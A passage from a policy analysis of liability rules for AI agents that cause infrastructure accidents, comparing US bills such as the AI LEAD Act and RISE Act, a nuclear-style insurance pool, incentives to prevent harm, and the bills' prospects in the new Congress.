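The scheme works less well when a shared model has a flaw. If all 100 agents failed together, other people would lose €980m, and the two layers would provide only €800m. Each member would also have to help pay for the others' accidents while paying for its own.

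Including developers in the pool would add money from the firms that can correct the shared flaw. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws on nuclear law to propose that developers of the most advanced AI carry strict but limited liability for catastrophes, with compulsory insurance. Such a scheme could cover losses that exceed the distributors' pool. Banks could use a similar arrangement for payments, with a much smaller fund because most misdirected payments are recoverable.

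### Prevention, money and evidence

The proposals differ most in which firm they would make responsible for preventing accidents, where the money would come from, and who would have to keep the evidence.

| Approach | Firm with the most reason to prevent harm | Source of money | Main evidence it would provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | Developer or integrator | Their own assets and insurance | Test results and logs that courts can demand |
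| Protection for disclosure | Operator or professional user | The user, if careless | Published descriptions of the model |
| Federal duty of care | Developer of an advanced model | Unsettled | Government tests |
| One named firm | The firm that holds the role | Compulsory insurance, and possibly a pool | Records the firm must keep to retain its authorisation |

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms hosting and deploying models may deserve a share. In infrastructure, the operator's share should usually be large because the operator sets the agent's permissions, but the developer should be responsible for fixing a flaw that affects many operators.

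Small integrators may be unable to pay damages, so any proposal that makes them liable needs either compulsory insurance or a solvent firm that must pay when they cannot. The AI LEAD Act would give deployers that backup role.

Each of the three firms holds part of the evidence. If the law names one firm as responsible, the victim does not have to collect records from all three, but that firm will still need the other two firms' records to prevent another accident and to recover its costs. The law would have to require those two firms to share them.

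### The wrong breaker under four proposals

The next table assumes that the model drew a bad inference and the distributor was careful. For the AI LEAD Act, it also assumes that the agent was defective, that companies can sue, and that the cap in the integrator's contract is unenforceable. It treats the RISE Act as if Congress had extended it to control rooms and contract claims.

| Who finally bears the €11.8m | Developer and integrator | Distributors and insurers | Resident and householders | Businesses |
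|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | €1.8m | €1.0m | €0 | €9.0m |
| AI LEAD Act | €11.8m | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Extended RISE Act | €0 | €2.0m | €0.8m | €9.0m |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | €1.8m | €1.0m | €0 | €9.0m |
| Nuclear-style pool | €0 | €11.8m | €0 | €0 |

The bakery would receive compensation under both the AI LEAD Act and the pool because both count lost trade as harm, although the money would come from opposite ends of the supply chain. If the pool excluded lost trade, the businesses would still lose €9.0m.

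Who pays matters more for prevention. Under the AI LEAD Act, the €150,000 check on switching commands would save the integrator up to €354,000 a year, provided it could pay the damages, so it would have a good reason to build the check in. The distributor would save nothing by adding the check itself. Under the pool, the distributor would directly bear only its €2.0m equipment loss and its €48,000 contribution. The check would therefore save it about €61,000 a year, too little for it to buy one voluntarily. The insurers and other members would have to require the check, as some AI insurers already require outside testing.

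If the cause was an out-of-date diagram, the pool would pay the same amounts without anyone having to prove the cause. Under the AI LEAD Act, the agent might not be defective, in which case the resident would have to sue the distributor for negligence under state law.

### Prospects in the new Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the legislative process starts over.

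| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in September 2025, not passed |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft from October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced in October 2026; reports differ on whether the senators formally introduced it |
| RISE Act | Introduced in June 2025, not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Not enacted; lapses in January 2027 |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
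| Trump America AI Act | Discussion draft from March 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute bills | Model texts that legislators can adopt |

Durbin, a lead sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, and Lummis, the lead sponsor of the RISE Act, did not seek re-election in 2026, so each bill will need a new lead sponsor. Hawley could reintroduce the AI LEAD Act, and his and Murphy's Senate terms run until January 2031.

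The Trump administration's support for AI developer liability may help proposals for new liability rules less than it appears to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. Bessent's views could therefore be cited for or against the AI LEAD Act.

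The duty-of-care draft is probably the federal proposal most likely to pass, because its negotiators include the Senate majority leader, the chair of the committee responsible and a senior Democrat. It would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats might demand stronger rights to sue in return for agreeing to override state laws, which could add parts of the AI LEAD Act or the CLAIM Act to the bill. If the talks fail, state legislatures that meet from January could take up the Future of Life Institute's texts, which would give developers a stronger reason to ask Congress for a national rule.
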